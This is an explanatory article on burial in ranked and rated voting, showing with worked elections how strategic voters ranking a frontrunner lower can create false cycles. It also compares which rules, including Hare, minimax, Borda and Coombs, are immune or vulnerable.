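# Burial in ranked and rated voting: how pushing a candidate down changes pairwise results and winners

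## What is burial, and how are candidates compared in pairs?

Burial, or burying, is a form of strategic voting. A voter who expects a strong candidate to win places him lower on the ballot than her true preferences would put him, to help someone she likes better. Burial is studied in social choice theory, which examines how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It requires at least three candidates and a ballot on which voters can rank or rate them. With only two candidates, an honest voter already puts the rival last, so she can't move him any lower.

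The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes sincere voters, who choose the ballot that best reflects their opinions, from strategic voters, who choose the ballot they expect to bring about the result they most want, given what they know of how others will vote. Very often the two ballots are the same. On a ranked ballot, a voter who is not indifferent between any two candidates has exactly one sincere vote, her true order of preference. Rated ballots leave more room for different sincere votes, so it is harder to say when a low score is insincere.

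Burial usually involves three candidates. The target is the candidate voters push down, normally the one who would win if everyone voted sincerely. The beneficiary is the candidate they want to win instead. The dark horse is a weaker candidate whom they insincerely put above the target but don't want to elect.

### Burying, compromising and truncating

A voter prefers A to B and B to C, an order abbreviated to ABC. If she thinks B is about to win, she can bury B by casting the ballot ACB. A is then the beneficiary and C is the dark horse.

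Suppose instead that she thinks A has no chance and is afraid of C. She might then vote BAC, ranking B above her favourite, A. This is called compromising, which means raising a candidate above his sincere place in order to elect him. Voting for the "lesser of two evils" is an example under plurality rule, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

She could also write down A and stop. That is truncation, which means leaving candidates unranked instead of ranking them insincerely.

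The terms "burying" and "compromising" come from Blake Cretney, who used them on a website about voting methods that is now offline. Green-Armytage (2013) credits him in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* and compares the two strategies. Voters who prefer another candidate to the sincere winner can compromise by moving that candidate up, or bury by moving the sincere winner down. In *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, Green-Armytage writes that the two strategies seem to cover most of what strategic voters can do. People have long experience of compromising in plurality elections, but a rule that often rewarded burying would lead into what Green-Armytage calls "somewhat unknown territory".

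The line between burial and truncation is less settled. Green-Armytage's page of definitions in *Voting methods* divides burying into two kinds: reversal, where the ABC voter casts ACB, and compression, where she ranks B and C equal. With three candidates, listing only A has the same effect as ranking B and C equal last, so truncation can count as a mild form of burying under this definition. The terms are still worth distinguishing because the two ballots change the margin between B and C by different amounts. If the ABC voter lists only A, she withdraws her vote for B over C, which shifts the margin by one vote. Casting ACB also adds a vote for C over B, for a total shift of two.

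One correspondent on a mailing list about election methods wanted a narrower definition, arguing that "burial" implies burying someone *under* something, and that the objectionable part is the use of a third candidate who might win by accident. James Green-Armytage answered that the wider definition had been in use for years and that a new criterion should have a new name. He agreed, though, that a voter who sincerely ranks the candidates ABC but votes ACB is plainly insincere and risks electing C.

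How much it hurts a candidate to be left unranked depends on how the voting rule treats unranked candidates. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, show this with a version of the Borda count, which awards points by place on each ballot. In one example, five voters fill two seats from five candidates. A first place is worth four points, and an unranked candidate gets none. On sincere ballots *b* has 13 points, *c* has 12 and *a* has 11, so *b* and *c* win. If a voter who ranks *a*, *b* and *c* in that order leaves *c* off her ballot, *c* loses two points and *a* takes the second seat. If she has ranked all five candidates, she can get the same result by moving *c* from third place to last.

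Lieberman and Jones then change the treatment of blanks so that every unranked candidate gets the points of the next free place. Leaving a candidate off the ballot now does that candidate little harm. In their example for this count, the voter lists only *a* and *b*, and *e* beats *a* to the second seat, 11 points to 10. She does better to bury *e* by filling in the whole ballot with *c* and *d* above *e*, which cuts *e* to nine points and gives *a* the seat.

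### One election, three contests

A small election with 100 voters and three candidates will serve as the running example:

- 45 voters rank ABC
- 20 voters rank BAC
- 20 voters rank BCA
- 15 voters rank CBA

Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, but no voter here holds ACB or CAB, the two rankings that put B last. One would expect this if A and C stood at opposite ends of a political spectrum with B between them. Because no voter holds ACB, no one will cast an ACB ballot if everyone votes sincerely.

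A pairwise contest compares two candidates by how many ballots rank each above the other. Nobody has to hold these contests separately, because a full ranking already contains the voter's answer for every pair. (Some reformers would ask for the answers directly. Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist, describe a ballot on which voters simply mark a preference in each of three head-to-head races.)

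The comparison between A and B depends only on which of the two each voter ranks higher, regardless of where C stands. The 45 ABC voters rank A higher, while the 20 BAC, 20 BCA and 15 CBA voters rank B higher. B therefore beats A by 55 (20 + 20 + 15) to 45, even though A has the most first preferences. Everyone except the 15 CBA voters prefers B to C, so B beats C by 85 to 15. The ABC and BAC voters prefer A to C, so A beats C by 65 (45 + 20) to 35.

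| Ballots | B against A | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ABC | A | B | A |
| 20 BAC | B | B | A |
| 20 BCA | B | B | C |
| 15 CBA | B | C | C |
| **Result** | **B, 55–45** | **B, 85–15** | **A, 65–35** |

B wins every pairwise contest he is in. Such a candidate is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied these comparisons. A candidate who wins every contest on the voters' true preferences is the *sincere* Condorcet winner. This distinction matters for burial because election officers see only the voters' ballots, which may not match their true preferences. A Condorcet rule is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

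There may be no candidate who beats all the others. Green-Armytage gives an example in which 35 voters rank ABC, 33 rank BCA and 32 rank CAB. A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, in which every candidate loses to another.

The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to such cases. It is the smallest group of candidates each of whom beats every candidate outside the group. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, joins the cycle just described and loses to A, B and C. The Smith set is then A, B and C. No smaller group qualifies. For example, neither A alone nor A and B together qualify, because C beats A. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the only member, so the Smith set in the 100-voter election is just B.

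An election with a sincere Condorcet winner is probably a fair place to start, since cycles look rare in practice. Foley and Maskin cite a study by Graham-Squire and McCune of 185 American ranked-ballot elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first preferences. All but two had a Condorcet winner. However, none of those elections used a Condorcet rule, and voters might fill in their ballots differently under one.

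### Two rules that agree on B

Hare, also known as instant-runoff voting, ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences and moves each of that candidate's ballots to the next candidate on it who is still in the race. It repeats this until one candidate remains.

In the 100-voter election, A starts with 45 first preferences, B with 40 and C with 15. C is eliminated, all 15 of C's ballots go to B, and B wins by 55 to 45. The last round is the pairwise contest between A and B.

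Minimax scores each candidate by the greatest number of voters who rank any single rival above him. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

B wins again under minimax, because at most 45 voters rank any one rival above him. The most voters against A in any contest is 55, in his contest with B, and the most against C is 85. Minimax is a Condorcet rule. If every voter ranks every candidate, a Condorcet winner has fewer than half the voters against him in any contest, while every other candidate has more than half against them in the contest with him, so minimax elects him. If there is a cycle, minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the cycle of 35, 33 and 32 voters, that is A, who has 65 votes against him in his loss to C, compared with 67 against B and 68 against C in their defeats.

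Hare is not a Condorcet rule, and its agreement with minimax here depends on B's 40 first preferences. Foley and Maskin give a very similar example with candidates Red, Purple and Blue. 45% of voters rank Red first and Purple second, 30% rank Blue first and Purple second, and 25% rank Purple first and Red second. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. But Purple has the fewest first preferences, so Hare eliminates it first and elects Red.

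That gives Blue supporters a reason to compromise. If just 3% of all voters moved Purple from second place to first, Purple would have 28% and Blue 27%. Blue would then drop out instead of Purple, and Purple would beat Red with 55%.

### No rule is free of strategy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any reasonable voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. The useful questions are therefore which strategies help voters under a given rule, when, and how often.

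Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that all significant voting systems in which chance plays no role can reward insincere voting, and Mark Satterthwaite published a version of the theorem in 1975. For ranked ballots, if voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and no single voter dictates the winner, then there is some set of preferences under which at least one voter can get an outcome she prefers by voting insincerely.

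The theorem guarantees one such case for each rule. It does not establish whether the insincere ballot involves burial or compromise, or how often the case would arise. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) points out that rules can therefore still be compared by the share of elections in which a group of voters could gain from misreporting.

### The puzzle of burial

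Compromising is easy to understand because the voter gives extra support to the candidate she wants to elect. Burial is less intuitive, as the 100-voter election shows.

B is the sincere winner, and the only voters who prefer A to B are the 45 who rank ABC. They cannot compromise, because they already rank A first. They also cannot change A's 55 to 45 loss to B. That contest counts how many ballots rank A above B, and all 45 of theirs already do. Moving B from second place to third would not change the count.

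When an ABC voter casts ACB, only the contest between B and C changes, and A takes no part in it. Pushing B further down can therefore help A only by changing how B does against C, and 45 votes are more than enough to turn B's victory over C into a defeat.

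## How can pushing one candidate down create a cycle or enlarge the Smith set?

If all 45 of A's supporters cast ACB instead of ABC, C beats B by 60 votes (45 + 15) to 40. The results of the other two contests don't change.

| Contest | Sincere ballots | After 45 voters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B, 55–45 | B, 55–45 |
| A against C | A, 65–35 | A, 65–35 |
| B against C | B, 85–15 | C, 60–40 |

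B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage (2023) uses this same election to illustrate burial in *A Dodgson-Hare synthesis* and calls the result a "false cycle" because it appears on the ballots but not in the voters' preferences. Several Condorcet rules, including minimax, then elect A.

The strategy works even if some of A's supporters stay sincere. B's sincere lead over C is 70 votes, and each switch from ABC to ACB cuts it by two. With 35 buriers, B and C tie at 50 votes each. The cycle therefore requires at least 36 buriers, four in five of A's supporters, which gives C a 51 to 49 win over B. Truncation wouldn't be enough, because B would still beat C by 40 to 15 if all 45 listed only A.

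C sincerely loses to both of the others, yet he is now in the Smith set. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, give a handy test for membership: a candidate belongs to the Smith set exactly when a chain of pairwise victories leads from him to every other candidate. On the sincere ballots C beats nobody, so he has no chain at all. After the burial he beats B, who beats A. A gets in too, because he beats C, who now beats B. The Smith set has grown from B alone to all three candidates. (A tie counts as a link in both directions, so the set already has three members when 35 voters bury B.)

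In a small electorate, a single ballot may be enough to create a cycle. Accurate Democracy's *Voting Cycles*, a web page on voting in councils, gives an example with seven voters and four motions in which C is the Condorcet winner. After one voter moves C below D, D beats C, C beats B, and B beats D, each by four votes to three.

Rejecting ballots that don't fit a political spectrum can prevent this kind of manipulation in some elections. In the 100-voter election, all the sincere rankings fit a spectrum running from A through B to C, but ACB doesn't. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016), in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, recall a classic result that with an odd number of voters, no group can manipulate a Condorcet rule if everyone's preferences and ballots must fit one spectrum fixed in advance. If voters may submit any ranking, as they could in most real elections,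 a false cycle is possible even when all the sincere preferences fit one spectrum.

### What burial leaves unchanged

Suppose a voter who prefers the beneficiary to the target moves the target down her ballot and keeps everyone else in the same order. This changes only the pairwise counts between the target and the candidates he drops below. The beneficiary was already above the target, so the counts in all of the beneficiary's pairwise contests stay the same.

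Burial alone cannot make the beneficiary a Condorcet winner, because any candidate who beat him on the sincere ballots still beats him.

Unlike burial, compromising (raising the beneficiary) doesn't change any of the target's contests, because a voter who prefers the beneficiary to the target already ranks the beneficiary higher. Green-Armytage uses this in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* to prove that compromising can't defeat a sincere Condorcet winner under a Condorcet rule. As the target, that winner still wins all his contests, so the rule still elects him.

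Even if strategic voters reordered their whole ballots, they couldn't improve the beneficiary's result against the target, because all their ballots already rank the beneficiary above the target. A target who is the sincere Condorcet winner therefore still beats the beneficiary on the final ballots.

Under a Condorcet rule, a group therefore can't replace the sincere Condorcet winner with a different Condorcet winner whom its members all prefer, a result Durand and colleagues describe as classic. To elect their candidate, the members have to vote so that there is no Condorcet winner.

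### Why every successful manipulation contains a burial

Suppose some voters change their ballots, in whatever way, and a Condorcet rule then elects someone they all prefer to the sincere Condorcet winner. The sincere winner can't be the Condorcet winner on the new ballots, or the rule would have elected him. So there must be at least one candidate he beats on the sincere ballots but not on the new ones.

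That candidate can't be the beneficiary, for the reason just given. He must be a third candidate, and he can only have gained votes against the target from strategists who sincerely rank the target above him. If everyone ranks all the candidates, at least one strategist must have reversed the two. Her ballot puts a dark horse above the target. (Where voters may leave candidates unranked, they can sometimes get the same result by omitting both.)

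The strategist may think of this as promoting the dark horse rather than demoting the target. Accurate Democracy gives "raising turkeys" as a nickname for the tactic, where a turkey is a candidate the voter is sure will lose. With three candidates, moving C up from ABC and moving B down both produce ACB. With more candidates, the two moves can produce different ballots. If a voter's true order is ADBEC, she can lift C over B by voting ADCBE, or drop B under C by voting ADECB. Both ballots help C against B, but the first also helps C against E, and the second also helps E against B.

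She might bury B without changing his place on the ballot. If she votes ACBDE, B is third, as on her sincere ballot, because D has dropped below him and C has risen above him. This is why the result holds for burial in the pairwise sense, which requires the strategists to insincerely rank someone above the target but not to give the target a worse place on the ballot.

### Who belongs to the new Smith set?

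The target's victory over the beneficiary also limits which candidates can be in the Smith set. Green-Armytage states in Proposition 1 of his 2023 paper that if voters who prefer the beneficiary to a sincere Condorcet winner get the beneficiary into the Smith set, the sincere Condorcet winner must be in it too.

Green-Armytage proves this in the *Online Appendix to “A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis”*. A majority sincerely prefers the target to the beneficiary, so if only voters outside that majority change their ballots, the target still beats the beneficiary. Every member of the Smith set beats every candidate outside it, so if the beneficiary is in the set, the target must be too.

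Besides the target and the beneficiary, the Smith set must contain at least one candidate who beats or ties the target. Otherwise the target would beat the beneficiary and everyone outside the set, making him the Condorcet winner and the set's only member. Since the target beat everyone on sincere ballots, this additional candidate is a dark horse whom the strategists have lifted above him.

In the 100-voter election, A beats C and C beats B, which is the shortest possible chain from the beneficiary to the target. With more candidates, the chain could be longer. For example, the beneficiary might lose to the dark horse but beat a fourth candidate who beats the dark horse.

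So if a rule always elects a member of the Smith set, it can elect the beneficiary only when the target, the beneficiary and at least one dark horse are all members. The Condorcet rules ranked pairs and Schulze always elect a member. Minimax can elect a candidate outside the set when there are four or more candidates, so the beneficiary could win without being a member. The strategists would still need a dark horse to stop the target from being the Condorcet winner.

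If the candidates and voters lie along a political spectrum, the dark horse has to be on the opposite side of the target from the beneficiary. Green-Armytage shows this as a step in another proof. The dark horse can beat the target only if the strategists and the voters who sincerely prefer the dark horse to the target together make up a majority. If the dark horse and the beneficiary were on the same side of the target, both groups would start from the same end of the spectrum, so the larger would contain the smaller. Even the larger group would be a minority, because the target beats both candidates on sincere votes. A's supporters therefore have to use C, from the far end of the spectrum, even though C is their last choice.

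Getting the beneficiary into the Smith set does not by itself benefit his supporters. Brandt and Lederer compare sets using a standard they attribute to the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn. When candidates join a set and none leave, the new set is better for a voter only if she prefers every newcomer to every old member. Going from B alone to A, B and C fails this test for an ABC voter because she prefers B to C. The Smith set is strategyproof by this standard, meaning that no voter can improve it by misreporting her preferences. Whether A's supporters gain depends on how the voting rule picks one winner from the three.

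### When burial elects the dark horse

The target does not always stay in the Smith set. Accurate Democracy claims that a target who was the sincere Condorcet winner always stays, but that claim is too strong. Proposition 1 shows this only when the beneficiary enters the set.

Suppose that in the same 100-voter election, the 15 CBA voters try to elect C by burying B. They vote CAB, which makes A their dark horse. A now beats B by 60 to 40 and still beats C by 65 to 35, so A is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. Every Condorcet rule therefore elects A, and the 15 voters get their last choice instead of B, their second choice.

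Six of them are enough to do this, because B's sincere lead over A is only 10 votes. With six buriers, A beats B by 51 to 49. A's supporters need 36 buriers to get C past B.

The two attempts end differently because A beats C, and neither group of buriers changes that result. When A's supporters use C as a dark horse, A still beats C, which completes the cycle. When C's supporters use A, no candidate beats A. Before burying, a group therefore has to know that some candidate will still beat the dark horse it raises.

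### When can a dark horse overtake the target?

On sincere ballots, B wins its pairwise contests, including the one against C by 85 to 15. Of those 85 votes, 45 come from A's supporters, who prefer A to B and can rank B below C instead.

At most, the strategists can get every voter who prefers the beneficiary to the target to rank the dark horse above the target. Against the dark horse, the target then keeps only the votes of those who rank him above both other candidates. The dark horse can therefore beat him if and only if those voters make up less than half of the electorate. If they make up exactly half, the strategists can force a tie.

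Of the 100 voters, 55 rank B above A and 85 rank B above C, but only 40 rank B above both. Because those 40 are less than half, C can beat B head-to-head if the voters who prefer A to B bury B below C.

Durand and colleagues use this count to define a stronger kind of winner. A candidate is a **resistant Condorcet winner** if, for every pair of rivals, more than half of the voters rank the candidate above both. An ordinary Condorcet winner only needs a majority against each rival separately, and different voters can make up each majority.

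In a three-candidate race, each candidate has only one pair of rivals, and being ranked above both means being ranked first. A resistant Condorcet winner in such a race is therefore a candidate with more than half of the first preferences. B has only 40, so B does not qualify.

With more candidates, he may need very few first preferences. Durand gives an example with nine voters and five candidates. One voter ranks A first. The other eight all rank A second, behind four different favourites with two supporters each. For any two of A's rivals, only four voters prefer one of them to A, so the other five rank A above both. A is a resistant Condorcet winner with a single first preference. (Hare would eliminate him in the first round.)

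Durand and colleagues prove that a candidate is a resistant Condorcet winner exactly when every Condorcet rule elects him on sincere ballots and no group can manipulate any of these rules to elect someone else they prefer. One direction follows from the count above. Whichever beneficiary a group supports, the voters who prefer the target to that beneficiary keep their sincere ballots. For each other candidate, more than half of all voters both keep their sincere ballots and prefer the target to that candidate, so he remains the Condorcet winner.

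The other half shows what a group can do if a Condorcet winner is not resistant. There are then two rivals whom he doesn't beat together in this sense. The group picks one who doesn't lose to the other as the beneficiary and uses the other as the dark horse. Everyone who prefers the beneficiary to the target, who is the Condorcet winner, ranks the beneficiary first, the dark horse second, the target third and everyone else below.

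On these ballots there is no Condorcet winner:

- The target no longer beats the dark horse.
- The beneficiary still loses to the target.
- The dark horse still doesn't beat the beneficiary.
- Every other candidate still loses to the target, because the strategists rank the target above them all.

The Condorcet criterion then allows any candidate to win, and at least one Condorcet rule elects the beneficiary. The strategists rank the target third rather than last. Ranking him lower could let a candidate outside their plan beat him as well.

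The choice of beneficiary in this proof also explains the results of the two burial attempts in the 100-voter election. B is vulnerable whether A's or C's supporters do the burying, because the same 40 voters rank B above both A and C in each case. But the construction works only for A, because A beats C.

The theorem covers all Condorcet rules together, so its condition is demanding. If the target isn't resistant, some Condorcet rule would let the beneficiary win, but that may not be the rule in use. Weaker conditions are enough to protect the target under particular rules.

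### What if sincere preferences already form a cycle?

If there is no sincere Condorcet winner, the sincere winner already loses to somebody. Buriers then don't have to reverse a contest. They may only need to make an existing defeat worse. Here is a small example:

- 35 voters rank ABC
- 30 voters rank BCA
- 25 voters rank CAB
- 10 voters rank BAC

A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Minimax elects A because his defeat is the smallest, with 55 votes against him, compared with 60 against B and 75 against C.

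The 10 BAC voters prefer B to A. If they bury A by casting BCA, C's victory over A grows from 55–45 to 65–35. Every pairwise contest keeps the same winner, and the Smith set still contains all three candidates. But the worst count against A is now 65, so minimax elects B, whose worst count is 60. Six of the 10 voters would have been enough to change the winner.

Now suppose that the 25 CAB voters try to elect C by burying A. They cast CBA, which moves 25 votes from A to B in the contest between those two. B now beats A by 65 to 35 and still beats C by 75 to 25. This makes B, the candidate these voters like least, the Condorcet winner, and A drops out of the Smith set. Eleven of the 25 voters burying A would be enough to produce this result.

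C's supporters had no reason to bury A, since C already beats him. C's problem is his heavy loss to B. As Durand points out in discussing minimax, the rival who keeps a sincere Condorcet winner from winning must be a third candidate, but in a sincere cycle the rival who blocks the sincere winner can be the beneficiary himself.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) note in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* that under any Condorcet rule a majority can elect whomever it wants by ranking him first. Here the 25 CAB voters and the 30 BCA voters, 55 in all, prefer C to A. If the BCA voters compromise by also ranking C first, C beats both A and B by 55 to 45. For cycles of this shape, the minimax test in Green-Armytage's appendix has the strategists rank their own candidate first and keep the sincere winner second instead of burying him.

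With four candidates, burial can push the target out of the Smith set while the beneficiary stays in. Suppose A is the sincere winner but his only pairwise victory is over D, while B, C and D form a cycle. All four are in the Smith set because A beats D, a member of the cycle. If enough of B's supporters rank D above A, A loses to everyone and the Smith set shrinks to B, C and D.

Proposition 2 in Green-Armytage's 2023 paper concerns Smith-Hare, a rule that eliminates everyone outside the Smith set and then uses Hare to choose among the rest. The proposition applies whether the sincere ballots produce a Condorcet winner or a cycle. If voters who prefer another candidate to the sincere winner get that candidate elected by changing their ballots, the new Smith set must still contain at least one member of the sincere Smith set.

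The proof has two cases. If the beneficiary was outside the sincere Smith set, the target beat him on the sincere ballots and still does, so the target must be in the new Smith set. If the beneficiary was already inside, he is the member who remains. The argument doesn't depend on the Hare eliminations, so it applies to any rule that always elects from the Smith set.

When there is a sincere Condorcet winner, only the first case is possible, and the target stays in the set, as in Proposition 1. In a sincere cycle, the second case gives the target much less protection, because the surviving member may be the candidate the strategists buried him to help. Even then, the target can drop out of a set containing the beneficiary only if the beneficiary beats him. A majority must therefore already prefer the beneficiary to the target, and under a Condorcet rule that majority could have elected the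 beneficiary without burying anyone.

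## Which voting rules can be beaten by burial at all?

A voter who buries B to help A already ranks A above B, so burial changes only the part of the ballot below A. If a voting rule never uses that part while A can still win, burying B cannot help A. Plurality, two-round runoff and Hare all work this way.

### Three immune rules

Green-Armytage proves in a few lines that each rule is immune to burial. Suppose B wins on sincere ballots and a voter who prefers A to B wants to bury B.

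Burial can't change the winner under plurality, which counts only first choices. A voter who buries B already prefers at least one other candidate, so ranking him lower takes no vote away from him.

In a two-round runoff, each voter names one candidate, and the two with the most votes go through to a second round. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and names someone other than B in the first round. Lowering her opinion of B can't change which two candidates go through. If A and B meet in the second round, she already votes for A. If A doesn't reach the second round, A has lost.

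Under Hare, a voter's ballot counts at each stage for the highest candidate on it who is still in the race, so it counts for candidates below A only after A drops out. Until then, every count and elimination is the same whether she ranks B just below A or last. Moving B to last therefore cannot change whether A wins.

In the 100-voter election, A's 45 supporters can all cast ACB under Hare, and B still wins by 55 to 45.

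A rule that is immune to burial can still be vulnerable to other strategies. Under plurality, A wins the same election with 45 votes, but the 15 CBA voters can elect B with 55 by compromising, which here means voting for B instead of C. Under Hare, B wins even if they vote sincerely, although voters can gain by compromising in other elections, such as Foley and Maskin's example with Red, Purple and Blue.

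Green-Armytage proves that plurality is the most vulnerable to compromising of the three rules. If no group can gain by compromising under plurality, none can under runoff or Hare either. In that case, for each rival, the plurality winner has more first preferences than there are voters who prefer that rival to him. While he is in the race, a rival can get votes only from voters who prefer that rival to him, so he leads in every round.

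### Later-no-harm and later-no-help

The mathematician Douglas Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, split this feature of Hare into two properties:

- **Later-no-harm:** if a voter adds more names at the end of her ballot, this should not hurt anyone she has already listed.
- **Later-no-help:** nor should the extra names improve the chances of anyone higher on her ballot.

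If a rule fails later-no-harm, A's supporters may have a reason to truncate, because listing B second could make A lose. If it fails later-no-help, they may have a reason to bury, because listing C second could make A win.

Minimax fails later-no-help in the 100-voter election. B wins if A's 45 supporters list only A, because at most 45 voters rank any one rival above B. The corresponding maximums are 55 for A and 65 for C. If all 45 supporters add C in second place, 60 voters rank C above B. A then wins, because A's maximum of 55 is the lowest of the three.

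A rule with both properties is immune to burial. Suppose a voter deletes every name below A from a sincere ballot. This can't change whether A wins, because adding those names back can neither help nor harm A. For the same reason, the result for A stays the same if the voter restores the names in a different order, with B last. The same argument works for a group of voters, changing one ballot at a time.

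A rule that satisfies only one of later-no-harm and later-no-help can still be beaten by burial. Minimax satisfies later-no-harm when it scores candidates by the number of voters against them, because adding a name below A doesn't put anyone above A and can't reduce the number of voters against anyone else. Woodall later described a variant that elects the candidate whose lowest vote total in any pairwise contest is highest. This variant satisfies later-no-help but not later-no-harm. If every voter ranks every candidate, the two versions always elect the same candidate, and burial works under both.

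Lieberman and Jones address this gap with separate tests for a voter who adds names to her ballot and one who reorders the names already there. A Borda count that gives unranked candidates no points passes later-no-help for added names but fails it for reordered ones, so a voter who ranks every candidate can still bury. The single transferable vote, which extends Hare to several seats, passes both versions of both properties. But all nine rules they study, including this one, fail another test because a voter can sometimes gain by swapping her favourite with another candidate.

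### What immunity costs

Woodall reports that supporters of the single transferable vote usually think it very important that later preferences can't affect earlier ones. But the philosopher Michael Dummett called the requirement "quite unreasonable".

Ignoring lower preferences protects Purple from burial, but it might be unreasonable because it also keeps Purple from winning the election with Red, Purple and Blue. Purple is the Condorcet winner, but Hare eliminates Purple first and elects Red. Blue's supporters prefer Purple to Red, but Hare never uses that preference because Purple is eliminated before Blue.

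A second drawback is that no rule with both properties can be monotonic if it also respects majorities, as Woodall (1997) proves in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*. A rule respects majorities if, whenever more than half the voters rank some set of candidates above everyone else, a member of that set wins. Under a rule that is not monotonic, moving the winner up on some ballots can make him lose.

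This opens the way to a strategy called push-over, in which voters support a weak candidate early on so that their favourite will face him in the last round. An election adapted from one of Woodall's shows how it works under Hare:

- 12 voters rank ABC
- 6 voters rank BCA
- 7 voters rank CAB

B drops out, his six ballots go to C, and C beats A by 13 to 12. If two of the ABC voters cast BCA instead, C drops out with seven first preferences. His ballots go to A, who beats B by 17 to 8. The two voters have elected their favourite by ranking him last. This isn't burial of C, because he moved up from third to second on their ballots.

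### Every Condorcet rule is vulnerable

A Condorcet rule must use the lower part of the ballot, because those rankings affect who wins each pairwise contest. Woodall proves that no Condorcet rule satisfies both later-no-harm and later-no-help, even if every voter ranks every candidate. If voters may truncate and the rule must still elect any Condorcet winner, it can satisfy neither. The two versions of minimax each satisfy one property because they can fail to elect a Condorcet winner when some voters truncate. Woodall concludes that the Condorcet principle is undesirable where voters may truncate. Someone who shares Dummett's view could just as well conclude that the two properties are too strong.

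Failing one of the properties doesn't by itself prove that a rule can be beaten by burial. Green-Armytage notes that a proof similar to Woodall's would show that it can. Three ballots are enough for such a proof: ABC, BCA and CAB.

Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. There is no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet rule may elect any of the three. Suppose it elects A. The first voter's ballot is ABC, but her true order might be ACB. If she had voted that way, C would have beaten both A and B, and the rule would have had to elect C. By burying C under B, she gets her favourite, A, elected instead.

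Electing B or C instead doesn't help, because the same argument applies to another voter:

| Rule elects | Ballot cast | Possible true order | Winner if that voter is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ABC | ACB | C |
| B | BCA | BAC | A |
| C | CAB | CBA | B |

In every row, the voter buries a sincere Condorcet winner and gets her first choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already guaranteed that a voter could sometimes gain from an insincere ballot under such a rule, and this argument shows that burial can produce that gain.

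*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) uses a similar three-voter argument against Maskin monotonicity, which requires a winner to keep winning as long as no ballot moves another candidate above that winner. Changing a ballot from ABC to ACB moves nobody above A, but A loses.

The three ballots are perfectly balanced, so one might suspect that the trouble is only in how a rule breaks ties. An example by Hugh Warren, a council member of the Electoral Reform Society, removes that doubt. It has 99 voters:

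- 16 rank ABC and 18 rank ACB
- 16 rank BAC and 17 rank BCA
- 15 rank CAB and 17 rank CBA

B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 50 to 49. Suppose the rule elects A, and one of the 18 ACB ballots comes from a voter whose true order is ABC and who buried B. Her sincere ballot would have given B a 50 to 49 win over C and made him the Condorcet winner. Likewise, if the rule elects B, a voter whose true order is BCA may have buried C by casting BAC, and if it elects C, a voter whose true order is CAB may have buried A by casting CBA.

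Warren set out to show that a later preference can harm an earlier one. In his example, a voter changes ACB to ABC, and A loses as a result. Burial reverses this change. The voter moves B below C, and A wins. When every ballot is complete, reversing any reordering that harms A helps him.

To extend the argument to more than three candidates, we can place D and any others below A, B and C on all three ballots. The extra candidates lose to each of the three, so the Condorcet winners are the same as before. But we must also assume that the rule elects A, B or C when those three form a cycle, because a Condorcet rule could elect D whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Rules that always elect from the Smith set meet this condition. So does minimax here, because all three voters prefer A to D, while at most two prefer any other candidate to A.

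The proof shows that burial works in at least one election under each of these rules, but the elections where it works, and how common they are, differ from rule to rule.

### Burial without a cycle: the Borda count

Under the Borda count, burial can defeat a candidate who still wins every pairwise contest. Suppose 40 voters rank ABC and 60 rank BAC. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. B wins with 160 points to A's 140 and C's 0.

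If the 40 ABC voters cast ACB, B loses 40 points and A wins with 140 points to B's 120 and C's 40. B still beats both A and C by 60 to 40, and 60% of voters still rank him first, so this burial would fail under any Condorcet rule and under plurality, runoff and Hare.

A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes he gets across all his pairwise contests. B's 160 points are his 60 votes against A plus his 100 against C. Burial cuts his votes against C to 60 under any rule. He still beats C, so a Condorcet rule elects him, but his Borda score falls to 120, which is low enough for A to win the Borda count.

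The dark horse is also much less dangerous. In the 100-voter election, A's supporters had to make C beat B before a Condorcet rule would elect A. Here C doesn't have to beat anyone, and 21 buriers are enough to overcome B's 20-point lead.

Extra candidates make burial more powerful. Suppose seven more candidates join this election and every voter sincerely ranks them below A and B. B still leads A by 20 points, but a voter who moves B from second place to tenth now takes eight points from him instead of one, so three such voters can elect A.

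Score and approval voting are open to burial too, with low ratings or withheld approvals doing the work of low ranks.

### Coombs: burial through last places

The Coombs rule resembles Hare, but in each round it eliminates the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. Unlike Hare, it is therefore vulnerable to burial, because voters can help eliminate a rival by ranking that candidate last.

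In the 100-voter election, C is last on 65 sincere ballots, A on 35 and B on none, so C drops out and B beats A by 55 to 45. If A's 45 supporters bury B, B is last on 45 ballots, A on 35 and C on 20. B then drops out first, and A beats C by 65 to 35. Only 36 buriers are needed, because B would then have one more last place than A.

Compromising, on the other hand, never works under Coombs. Suppose B is the sincere winner and some voters who prefer A to B move A up. Their ballots stay the same from B downwards. While B is in the race, the last remaining candidate on each of those ballots is B or someone ranked below B, so every candidate has as many last places as before. The eliminations are therefore the same, and B still wins.

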